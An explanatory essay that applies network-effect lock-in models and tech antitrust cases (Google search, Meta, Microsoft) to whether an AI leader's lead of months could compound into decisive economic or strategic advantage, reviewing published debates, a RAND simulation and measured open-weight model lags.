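In the final version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), people arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Some naturally prefer A and others B, but everyone gets more from a technology that more people have already adopted. If *n*ₐ and *n*ᵦ are the numbers of earlier adopters, someone who prefers A gets *a* + *rn*ₐ from A and *b* + *rn*ᵦ from B, where *a* is greater than *b*. That person will choose B anyway if

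*n*ᵦ − *n*ₐ > (*a* − *b*)/*r*.

Suppose that A and B are messaging programs and that each person values their favourite 5 points more than the other. Each existing user adds 2 points to a program's value. People will then give up their favourite once the other program is three users ahead, because a three-user lead is worth 6 points.

| Arrival | Prefers | Chooses | Users of A | Users of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
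| 1 | A | A | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | B | B | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | A | A | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | A | A | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | B | B | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | A | A | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | A | A | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | B | A | 6 | 2 |
| 9 | B | A | 7 | 2 |

Four of these nine people prefer B, but from the eighth arrival onward everybody joins A. If three of those four had happened to arrive first, everybody after them would have joined B.

When the two preferences are equally common, one program locks in the market after nine arrivals on average, and the chance of lock-in within 21 arrivals is 94 per cent. Even if 60 per cent of people prefer A, B wins 23 per cent of the time. Once A has 1,000 users, a newcomer with no users must offer something worth 2,000 points more. Arthur found that expectations can make lock-in more likely, because people who think A will win may join it before its lead justifies the choice.

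Lock-in occurs only if the benefit of extra users keeps growing. If that benefit stopped growing at 4 points, it could never outweigh a 5-point preference, and both programs would survive. The model also leaves out companies that cut prices or pay early users to join.

IIASA cites the QWERTY keyboard and the VHS videotape as examples of lock-in, and says VHS beat a technologically better format, Betamax. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute both examples. They found that the best-known evidence that a rival keyboard was faster came from trials the rival's inventor had probably helped to run, and that early VHS tapes could record for longer than Betamax tapes. Arthur's model shows that a market can settle on the worse technology, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

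### Google's search engine

In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), he found that Google's share of American searches rose from 80 per cent in 2009 to nearly 90 per cent in 2020, and was nearly 95 per cent on mobile devices. Microsoft's Bing, the nearest rival, had 6 per cent, although Microsoft had spent close to $100 billion on search over two decades.

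Google paid Apple, Samsung and other companies more than $26 billion a year to make it the default search engine in their browsers and on their phones. These agreements covered about half of all searches. Mehta found that the agreements deprived rivals of the data they needed to improve, and that Google used the resulting profits to pay for the next round.

Google replies that it won these contracts by offering the best product at the best price. Mehta accepted that its search engine was the best, but he did not have to work out how much of its share came from quality and how much from the payments, because the law required only that the agreements seem capable of helping significantly to preserve the monopoly. Microsoft's Edge browser offers a clue to the split. Bing is the default there and handled about 80 per cent of searches. That figure overstates the power of defaults, because people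 who dislike Microsoft's products can easily install another browser, and their searches are then not counted.

In a field experiment, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues made Google users choose a search engine, and Bing's share rose by only about one percentage point. But when they paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, a third wanted to keep it. Many people seem to stay with Google because they have never seriously tried anything else. A rival like Bing has to get people to try its product as well as improve it, and Google's payments for default placement made that harder.

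Google probably gained its lead by having better search results, and being the default search engine and having more click data helped it stay ahead. The data matters most for rare queries, which a small search engine sees too seldom to learn from, whereas even Bing gets plenty of clicks on common ones.

The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, but in September 2025 Mehta refused to order the sale. He banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, browser and AI assistant. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google*, he also ordered Google to share some of its search index and user data with rivals and to offer them its search results. Google may still pay to be the default as long as the contract isn't exclusive. Mehta entered the final judgment in December 2025, and PPC Land's *Google files appeal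 challenging six year search remedies* reports that it will last six years.

Both sides appealed early in 2026. Google wants the whole ruling overturned, and the government wants a ban on payments, arguing that without one Google can use its monopoly profits to outbid everyone. In the autumn they jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are also arguing over how to carry out the remedies, and Google told Mehta that the enforcers were demanding more than he had intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

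AI assistants could take searches away from Google without building a better search engine. In May 2025, Apple executive Eddy Cue testified that searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in April, and he blamed AI. Google answered that its total searches were still growing, including those from Apple devices. Both statements could be true if people were using Google's own app more. Google's search revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was about 15 per cent higher than a year earlier, so any loss of traffic had not yet shrunk the business.

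Mehta called generative AI products a potential threat to Google's dominance and extended the data-sharing order to companies that make them. In October 2026 the government's lawyers were still quoting that description and warning that Google might use its profits to end the threat. The lawyers have an interest in presenting Google as dominant, but they would have had trouble denying a large fall in its share if one had occurred.

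### Facebook, MySpace and TikTok

Facebook began as a trailing rival to MySpace, which opened in 2003 and was the most popular social network in the United States by 2006. Facebook started at Harvard in 2004, spread to other colleges, and opened to the general public in 2006. It overtook MySpace in American visitors in 2009. News Corporation, which had paid $580 million for MySpace's parent company in 2005, sold MySpace in 2011 for about $35 million.

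Arthur's model counts all of a technology's users, but people on a social network care mostly about whether their own friends are there. At a college where everyone had joined Facebook, a student lost little by ignoring MySpace's millions of other members. Accounts on both sites were free, so people could keep both while their friends moved. MySpace also helped Facebook by crowding its own pages with advertisements.

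Facebook proved harder to displace. In 2011 Google launched Google+, a social network with similar features, and promoted it to users of its other products. Google had the engineers and the money, but most people's friends were already on Facebook, and Google closed the consumer version of Google+ in 2019.

Facebook bought the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012 and the messaging app WhatsApp in 2014. In December 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the company, now called Meta, for buying rivals to protect a monopoly in "personal social networking". By the time the case came to trial, TikTok had changed the market. The Chinese-owned app reached the United States in 2018. It uses an AI algorithm to show people videos that match their interests, whoever made them, so a new user could enjoy it without having any friends there. By early 2025 more than 170 million Americans used it each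 month.

Meta responded by filling its own apps with short videos from strangers. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Americans spent only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends. Faster mobile data had made it easy to watch video anywhere, and people were sharing more of their news in group chats. To see which apps people treated as substitutes, the court considered evidence from several periods when apps were unavailable, including India's ban on TikTok and an outage at Meta in 2021. It ruled in November 2025 that Meta competed with TikTok and YouTube and had no monopoly.

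The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the case turned on whether Meta has a monopoly now, not whether it had one when it bought Instagram and WhatsApp. The FTC could therefore be right that those purchases protected Facebook for years. Facebook still has more than 3 billion users. TikTok took some of their time, but Meta could offer similar videos to people who already had accounts, which was much easier than persuading people to leave Facebook for Google+. In October 2026 the FTC was pressing the appeals court to reinstate the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

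### Microsoft on computers and phones

In the 1990s more than nine in ten personal computers ran Microsoft's Windows. Developers wrote programs for it because it had the most users, and people bought it because it had the most programs. IBM spent heavily on a rival operating system, OS/2, but only about 2,500 programs ran on OS/2 when Windows had some 70,000.

Microsoft was more worried about Netscape, which made a web browser. If developers wrote their programs for browsers, people could run them on any computer and would have less reason to buy Windows. Microsoft gave away its own browser, Internet Explorer, and used contracts to keep computer makers and internet providers from promoting Netscape's. The government sued in 1998, and two years later a judge ordered Microsoft to split in two. An appeals court reversed that order in 2001 but agreed that the company had illegally maintained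 its monopoly. Under the settlement that followed, Microsoft had to let computer makers promote rival browsers and disclose how other companies' software could work with Windows. By then Netscape had lost most of its users.

Microsoft then failed to carry its lead over to phones. It had sold phone software since the early 2000s, but Apple released the iPhone in 2007 and the first phone running Google's Android followed in 2008, both designed around a touchscreen. Microsoft did not release a comparable system, Windows Phone, until late 2010. Reviewers liked it, but developers were already writing apps for the other two systems. In 2014 Microsoft bought Nokia's phone business for more than $7 billion. Windows Phone's share of smartphone sales never rose much above 3 per cent, and Microsoft stopped developing the system in 2017.

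Microsoft still had hundreds of millions of Windows users, but their programs didn't run on phones, so a phone buyer gained little from them. A shortage of programs now held Microsoft back, as it had OS/2. In 2019 Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates blamed the antitrust case for distracting the company at the crucial time. His explanation is convenient for him and hard to check, but if he is right, the lawsuit may have limited Microsoft more than the settlement did.

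### What limited these leads

Four kinds of change can weaken a network effect, and each alters Arthur's model in a different way.

| Change | Effect in the messaging example | Case |
|---|---|---|
| A new platform | Both programs start again with no users | Microsoft on phones |
| People can use several services | Trying B no longer means giving up A's users | Facebook and MySpace |
| Interoperability, so that rival products work together | Users of either program count for both, so only preference matters | Web browsers |
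| A court ruling | The leader must share data or give up some contracts | Google since 2025 |

Interoperability can make a dominant platform easier to displace, as happened with Internet Explorer. It had over 90 per cent of browser use in the early 2000s, but Google's Chrome, launched in 2008, overtook it within about four years. Most web pages worked in any browser, so people could switch to Chrome and still visit the same sites. A few sites worked only in Internet Explorer, and offices that depended on them were among the last to switch.

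A new platform doesn't always hurt the leader. Google's search share was higher on phones than on computers because it owned Android and paid Apple to be the default on the iPhone. Facebook had its own app early in the smartphone era and bought two other popular ones.

American courts have more often restricted how dominant companies behave than broken them up. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three recent attempts to break up large technology companies, all unsuccessful. The cases are also slow. The government sued Google over search in October 2020, and six years later the appeals court had not ruled. In the meantime, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which may do more to change how people search for information than any remedy Judge Mehta ordered in the case.

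TikTok and the makers of AI assistants came from outside the markets they disrupted, as did Apple and Google when they took the phone market from Microsoft. The closest imitators, Bing, OS/2 and Google+, made little headway even though some of the world's richest companies backed them. Facebook and Chrome are the main exceptions, and neither had to win over all of the leader's users at once. The outsiders also left much of the original lead in place. Windows, for example, still runs on most personal computers.

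## How compounding growth changes what a fixed time lag is worth

An AI developer might stay ahead because its models help it build better models, much as a popular social network stays ahead because its users attract more users. How much a three-month lag matters then depends on how the leader's capability grows.

### Growth with a constant doubling time

Suppose the leader's capability doubles every *D* months and the follower repeats its progress *L* months later. The leader has always had *L* more months of growth, or *L*/*D* more doublings, so it is

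2^(*L*/*D*)

times as capable as the follower. A lag of 3 months and a doubling time of 3.6 months, both close to recent measurements for AI, give a ratio of about 1.8. The ratio stays the same for as long as the doubling time does.

| Doubling time | Ratio with a lag of 3 months |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 1.4 |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 |
| 1 month | 8 |
| Half a month | 64 |

The size of a lead therefore depends on both the lag and the doubling time. A six-month lag when capability doubles every year leaves about the same ratio between the leader's capability and the follower's as a two-week lag when it doubles every month. If progress speeds up, the follower must shorten its lag in proportion to the doubling time to keep that ratio from growing.

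### Growth toward a limit date

If better AI speeds up AI research enough, the doubling time itself keeps falling. In a simple model, capability *A* grows at a rate proportional to its own square, *kA*². The solution is a hyperbola,

*A* = 1/(*k*(*T* − *t*)),

which rises to infinity at a limit date *T*. A follower with a lag of *L* is on the same curve, but its limit date is *T* + *L*. Dividing the leader's capability by the follower's gives

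(*T* − *t* + *L*)/(*T* − *t*).

| Time left before the leader's limit date | Ratio with a lag of 3 months |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.25 |
| 0.1 year (about five weeks) | 3.5 |
| 0.01 year (under four days) | 26 |

Growth can also be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity by a fixed date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that AI improves in cycles, since developers have to build a system before it can help with the next one. Capability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if infinitely many cycles fit before that date, so cycle lengths must shrink toward zero fast enough. If cycles can't become shorter than some minimum, capability stays finite, however much each cycle adds.

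The advantage from a fixed lag can still grow without limit if the growth rate keeps rising. Suppose the number of doublings the leader has completed itself doubles every year, from one at the start to two after one year and four after two. A leader three months ahead of its rival then leads by a factor of 1.1 at the start, 5.8 after four years and about 1,160 after six.

### Why real growth must leave the curve

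No real process follows a hyperbola all the way to its limit date. Ord lists several possible ceilings on capability, including the best chips silicon allows, the best algorithms for neural networks, and the supply of training data. Growth may slow before it reaches a ceiling, because cycles will probably stop getting shorter. An AI can rewrite the software around a fixed model in seconds, but a better method for the main stage of training takes months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades.

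Ord considers it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI took over more of the research, become a fast exponential once cycles could get no shorter, and finally level off. If the doubling time never fell below one month, the leader's level would never be more than 8 times that of a follower three months behind. The follower would reach the ceiling three months after the leader, and the two would then be equal.

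On this path, the leader's advantage is large for only a limited time. The leader would have to use it before the follower reached the ceiling, as Prussia did with the needle gun.

### Why a ratio of capability is not a ratio of power

The ratio also depends on the scale of measurement. Ord gives the example of Elo chess ratings. A rating of 2,800 is only 1.17 times a rating of 2,400, but the stronger player's odds are ten to one under the Elo system. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in rating and therefore exponentially in odds, and neither scale is obviously the right one.

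Some measures can even reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. If one AI never fails at a task and another fails once in a thousand attempts, the first has an infinite average time between failures, but their success rates are 100 and 99.9 per cent. That difference might determine who can run a factory without supervision but hardly matter for designing a weapon.

A ratio of 26 on some index therefore doesn't mean that the leader would win a war, or even that it has 26 times as much of anything useful for fighting one. For instance, even a millionfold lead in computing power helps very little in breaking a sound cipher.

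### Kokotajlo's case for a lead of months

The AI researcher Paul Christiano expected the arrival of advanced AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people inferred that progress would be continuous and spread among many competitors, so no single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. In 2019 Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's premise but argued there was still at least a 30 per cent chance that one project would gain such an advantage.

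He began with military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could have conquered the world of 1910. If a 30-year lead was enough during the industrial era, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when progress is 10 to 100 times faster. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

The leader would also have to keep its lead for a few years. Kokotajlo thought it could, because leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much as research. Britain had failed to keep its machinery at home, but he thought a company could guard its secrets better than a whole economy could. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four years to catch up. He also expected the leader to extend its lead, since it could use its own secret ideas as well as everyone's public ones.

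Readers questioned the historical comparison. One replied that the Germany of 1939 would have run out of fuel in 1910 because the industry of the time could not have supplied its tanks. The same reader mentioned Afghanistan, where the United States lost despite a lead of decades in equipment. Another said that a 30-year lead might be enough for a great power but not for a company. A project spending a billion dollars a year is about one hundred-thousandth the size of the world economy, so it would have to double about 17 times to match the rest of the world.

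Christiano objected mainly on economic grounds. Companies let others use their inventions for money, which they spend on further research and on other companies' inventions. A project that kept everything to itself would soon have less technology than competitors that traded. He also thought that progress depended more on computing power, energy and data than on a few people's insights. To have more computing power than all its rivals combined, a project would need a large share of the world's spending, and would then look more like a coalition of states than a company.

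Kokotajlo answered that investors already fund AI companies through years of losses and that a government could pay for a secret project out of taxes. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead and win a war, and that this could happen over shorter periods as progress sped up. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about companies. A company can sell access to a model without revealing how it works, which weakens the objection from trade. Customers may still learn something from the model's output, however.

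### Two cars on a ramp

Kokotajlo later found that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time, a mistake he thought none of his critics had noticed. He explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("soft takeoff" is gradual AI progress and "DSA" is decisive strategic advantage).

He compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. As with Bostrom's cyclists, the distance between them grows while the time gap stays at three seconds. Both formulas above assume this kind of growth.

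A project gets many of its ideas from public research. Kokotajlo compares this to a wind that blows equally on two cars, and imagines that it supplies 90 per cent of the front car's acceleration. The distance between the cars would grow a little, but the time between them would shrink greatly, because the car behind would soon cover the same distance much faster.

Suppose a leader has 300 secret ideas and its follower gains 100 ideas a year. The leader is three years ahead. If public research speeds up everyone's progress so that the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, those 300 ideas give the leader a lead of less than four months. It would need 3,000 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

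Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead while AI progress accelerated would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. He still believed a shorter lead is enough when progress is faster. He also thought one corporation could probably gain a decisive advantage if it was doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

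His correction makes a decisive advantage less likely but doesn't rule it out. If public research shortens the lag and the doubling time by the same proportion, the ratio 2^(*L*/*D*) stays the same, so the leader keeps its relative capability even though its lead is fewer months long. When a reader asked whether the power to dominate others should depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time, Kokotajlo agreed that there was probably a better way to build the model.

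### Catching a leader that stops

The wind in Kokotajlo's example blows on both cars, but a follower may also learn from the leader directly. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models both sources of a follower's progress. Its own research adds a fixed amount each month, *a*, while learning from the leader closes a fixed share, *δ*, of whatever gap remains. If the leader stops when the gap is *G*, the follower catches up after

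ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ*

months. Suppose the follower was six months behind and owed four-fifths of its progress to the leader. It closes a sixth of the original gap per month at first, but as it runs out of things to copy, that falls to a thirtieth, which is all its own research can add. Catching up takes 12 months, twice the original lag. A leader whose rival depends on copying can therefore afford a longer pause than its lag suggests.

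In Gan's full model, computing power keeps growing even if both sides agree to stop improving their AI, so a follower that secretly broke the agreement later would catch up faster. It would need 12 months at the start, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years, although the capability gap had not changed. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader and no need to copy would catch up in 4.4 months. Gan took the six- and twelve-month figures from a scenario, so they illustrate how the model works and are not estimates of any real country's position.

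### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson asks whether a country could gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone. For much of recent history, large economies have doubled about every 30 years. But once AI and robots can do all the work that people do, a country can turn its output into more AI and robot workers, which produce more output. Davidson thinks growth would then keep accelerating, although he notes that most economists don't expect this.

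He uses the same hyperbola as above, written as

*Y* = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start. A country's limit date is 1/(*kY*₀), so a smaller economy follows the same path as a larger one after a fixed delay. Suppose the larger economy would reach its limit in 20 years and the smaller one starts with 80 per cent of its output. The smaller one would reach its limit in 25 years, a lag of five years. The larger economy is 1.25 times as big at the start, twice as big after 15 years and six times as big after 19.

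The model treats each country in isolation. Davidson points out that countries that trade grow together, so the United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow the countries producing the other three-quarters if they traded with one another. The leader would need more than half of world output, alone or with allies, and the United States and its allies already have that much. Davidson also estimates that if AI did for America what the Industrial Revolution did for Britain, the American share of world output would rise to about 70 per cent.

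Leaving the world economy would be expensive, since no country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. An economy that doubled every year would recover from that in about 19 months, so a government might accept the loss. Alternatively, it could withdraw from trade gradually.

He thinks diffusion is a much stronger objection. Just by announcing o1, a model that improved its answers by working on them for longer, OpenAI made such systems easier for others to reproduce. Foreign buyers can take robots and chips apart. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would profit from helping to build advanced robots in places such as Germany, and would compete to do so. Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world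 only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks that effort might come from a small group that had seized power, or from an American-led alliance trying to outgrow authoritarian countries.

A country that pulled ahead might still lose its advantage when it reached the limits of technology and others caught up. Davidson suggests the country could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space first, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth.

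Davidson thinks a single company is less likely to outgrow the world. If a company had a monopoly on the best AI for nine months and began with $1 trillion of machines and factories, these would have to double every month to exceed the $400 trillion that everyone else owns. He expects them to double about once a year soon after AI can replace human workers. At that rate, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion of machines and factories when its monopoly ended.

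### Whether copying would speed up too

Kokotajlo replied that Davidson overestimated diffusion, because people would keep copying at human speed. If China's progress became 100 times faster, American engineers would still need about as long as they do now to reverse-engineer a Chinese product, and it would be obsolete by the time they finished. He also expected spying to become harder, because AI systems would do the secret work and few humans would know enough to betray it.

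Davidson asked why AI should speed up invention more than copying, since a copier starts with a finished product as a clue. Kokotajlo agreed that copying might speed up almost as much if both sides had equally good AI. But he was imagining a follower with AI six months behind the leader's during the fastest period of progress. That follower could copy faster than people do now, but still far more slowly than the leader could invent. Davidson accepted that this was plausible, and estimated that a six-month lead might then be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast.

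Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagreed about whether the follower would have time to catch up. Davidson thought software progress would eventually slow. The follower would then have equally good AI, and perhaps years to catch up while both sides built factories. Kokotajlo expected the factories to multiply so soon that the leader would control most of the useful ones before the follower's AI caught up. Their disagreement depends largely on how fast machines can build more machines, which nobody can yet measure. Kokotajlo also assumed that nobody would attack the leader or cut off its trade in the meantime.

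### A simulation of leads that feed on themselves

The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, by Tobias Sytsma, tries to find out under what conditions a lead grows or fades. Its model follows a leader and a follower through four gaps: the quality of their AI (*x*), how widely they use it (*z*), their hardware (*h*) and their income (*y*). Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. After the initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year by

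*x*: *λ*₁*x* + *βz*

*z*: *λ*₂*z* + *ρx* − *τ*(*z* − *h*)

*h*: *λ*₃*h* + *μy*.

The number *λ*₁ is negative if copying erodes the leader's advantage in quality, and positive if better AI helps build still better AI. *λ*₂ and *λ*₃ are always negative. Using AI widely helps improve it (*β*), better AI leads to wider use (*ρ*), and higher income pays for hardware (*μ*). The term with *τ* applies only when the leader lacks the hardware to use its AI as widely as it wants. In that case, *h* also replaces *z* in the first line.

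The most direct route to dominance is an intelligence explosion, in which *λ*₁ is positive. The other is accumulation, in which the lead grows even though copying erodes it. If hardware is plentiful, this happens when *βρ* is greater than *λ*₁*λ*₂. In one of Sytsma's examples, *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9 and both *λ*s are −0.2, so *βρ* is 0.81, *λ*₁*λ*₂ is 0.04, and the gap widens. In another, *β* is 0.05, *ρ* is 0.1 and both *λ*s are −0.25, so *βρ* is only 0.005, *λ*₁*λ*₂ is 0.0625, and the gap closes. If hardware is scarce, the leader can instead spend its extra income on more hardware, use its AI more widely, and earn still more.

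Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values and counted how often the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. If two economies start equal, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points faster each year to get that far ahead in that time.

| Length of head start | Hundredfold gap, if investment adjusts quickly | Hundredfold gap, if it adjusts slowly |
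|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the two sides converged, which was in 20 to 24 per cent of runs.

These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not real-world probabilities. He drew *λ*₁ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs, or 2,500, should have included an intelligence explosion from the beginning. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had one. Roughly 78 per cent of the runs with an intelligence explosion therefore reached the threshold, compared with about 5 per cent of the others. The overall figure of 40 to 60 per cent mostly reflects the share of runs set up so that AI would speed up its own progress.

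The upper limit of 0.5 is partly a guess, based on the assumptions that automating research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress affects the quality gap, and that a quarter of the resulting advantage survives copying. The 82 other runs are perhaps more informative, because they show that a lead could compound even while copying eroded it. In 80 of them, the leader compounded its lead by reinvesting its income in hardware.

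### Early and late responses

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The policy he calls full-stack denial slows the leader's research and limits its hardware. Ecosystem containment is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years.

| Policy, begun at a fivefold gap | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
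|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

According to Sytsma's summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a hundredfold gap between leader and follower was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 without one, but in some explosions it took only three years. Strong denial stopped an intelligence explosion about 25 per cent of the time if the follower acted early. When it failed, it delayed the hundredfold gap by only 1.3 years on average.

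Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully, but his results support this best for intelligence explosions. In the other cases, strong denial worked three times as often as weak denial at the same fivefold gap, while starting somewhat earlier made little difference. The model also leaves out what these policies would cost. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income could restrict the leader's hardware only if it or its allies controlled something the leader needed, such as chipmaking machines.

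The model has no third countries that could join the weaker side, and it assumes that AI can replace all human labour and never escapes its owners' control. Gaps in the model can also grow without limit. Sytsma notes that if copying became easier as the gap widened, the gap might stop growing at some very large size.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* doesn't claim that a country with a hundred times its rival's income could force the rival to obey. North Korea's economy is well under a hundredth the size of the American one, but its nuclear weapons make it dangerous to attack.

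## Which historical checks carry over to AI

Open-weight AI models trail the best closed ones by months, and the length of the tasks that the best models can complete doubles about every four months. Both the lag and the doubling time affect whether a trailing company or country could still check the leader, though they matter more for some checks than for others.

### How researchers measure the lag

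Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the world's best model from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines scores on many tests. For each day, it measured the lag from the latest date on which the world's best model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. The average lag would have been six months if the open-weight model had needed the higher score to count as having caught up. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the average at three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

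In cybersecurity, open-weight models were six to seven months behind the leaders in October 2026, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place it between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leaders had since reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

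Britain's AI Security Institute found a slightly shorter lag in the summer. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2, an earlier model, four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on simulated attacks against whole networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025.

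The lag also changes from day to day. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached that model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November. No better open-weight model had replaced it by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

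### Why the true lag is probably longer

These measurements compare released models, but a company can use a model internally long before selling access to it. Suppose a leader has its best model for three months before releasing it, and capability doubles every 3.6 months. A follower that seems three months behind is actually six months behind, and the leader is 3.2 times as capable instead of 1.8. Followers also hold models back, as Moonshot did when it announced Kimi K3 before publishing the weights, so the measured gap is too small only by the extra time the leader waits.

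Open-weight models may also look better on public tests than they are, because their developers can train for those tests. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Part of that difference may arise because some of the companies that host open-weight models for the testers run them badly. At the same doubling time, a nine-month lag would make the leader nearly six times as capable.

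### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

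In March 2025, METR originally estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled every seven months over the previous six years. At that rate, a four-month lead made the leader about 1.5 times as capable as its rival, and at the current rate it makes the leader 2.2 times as capable. Compounding returns would shorten the doubling time. But METR had already found a doubling time of about four months for 2024 and early 2025, before AI did much of the research, so most of the change must have had other causes.

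Open-weight models may be improving faster than closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates from trends in METR's data that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, with doubling times of 3.9 months for open models and 5.5 for closed. At those rates, the lag would shrink by almost five months a year and disappear in under a year. But Epoch's estimate of the average lag in general ability has risen by a month, while AISI's estimates of the lag in cybersecurity have fallen.

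The most direct evidence of compounding comes from Anthropic, which gave METR staff unusual access to its research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they found that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing research. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

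In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a one-time doubling of speed only squares the ratio between leader and follower (from 1.8 to 3.2 for a three-month lag). The ratio keeps growing only if progress keeps speeding up.

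Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that much faster coding need not make research equally fast. If a researcher spends half their time coding and AI makes coding ten times faster, the whole job still takes 55 per cent as long, a speed-up of only about 1.8 times. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

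Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) says that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Yet in November, The News International reported on an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He may have had newer work in mind, or meant something broader by the term. DeepMind's October report is better evidence because it is based on a measured trend.

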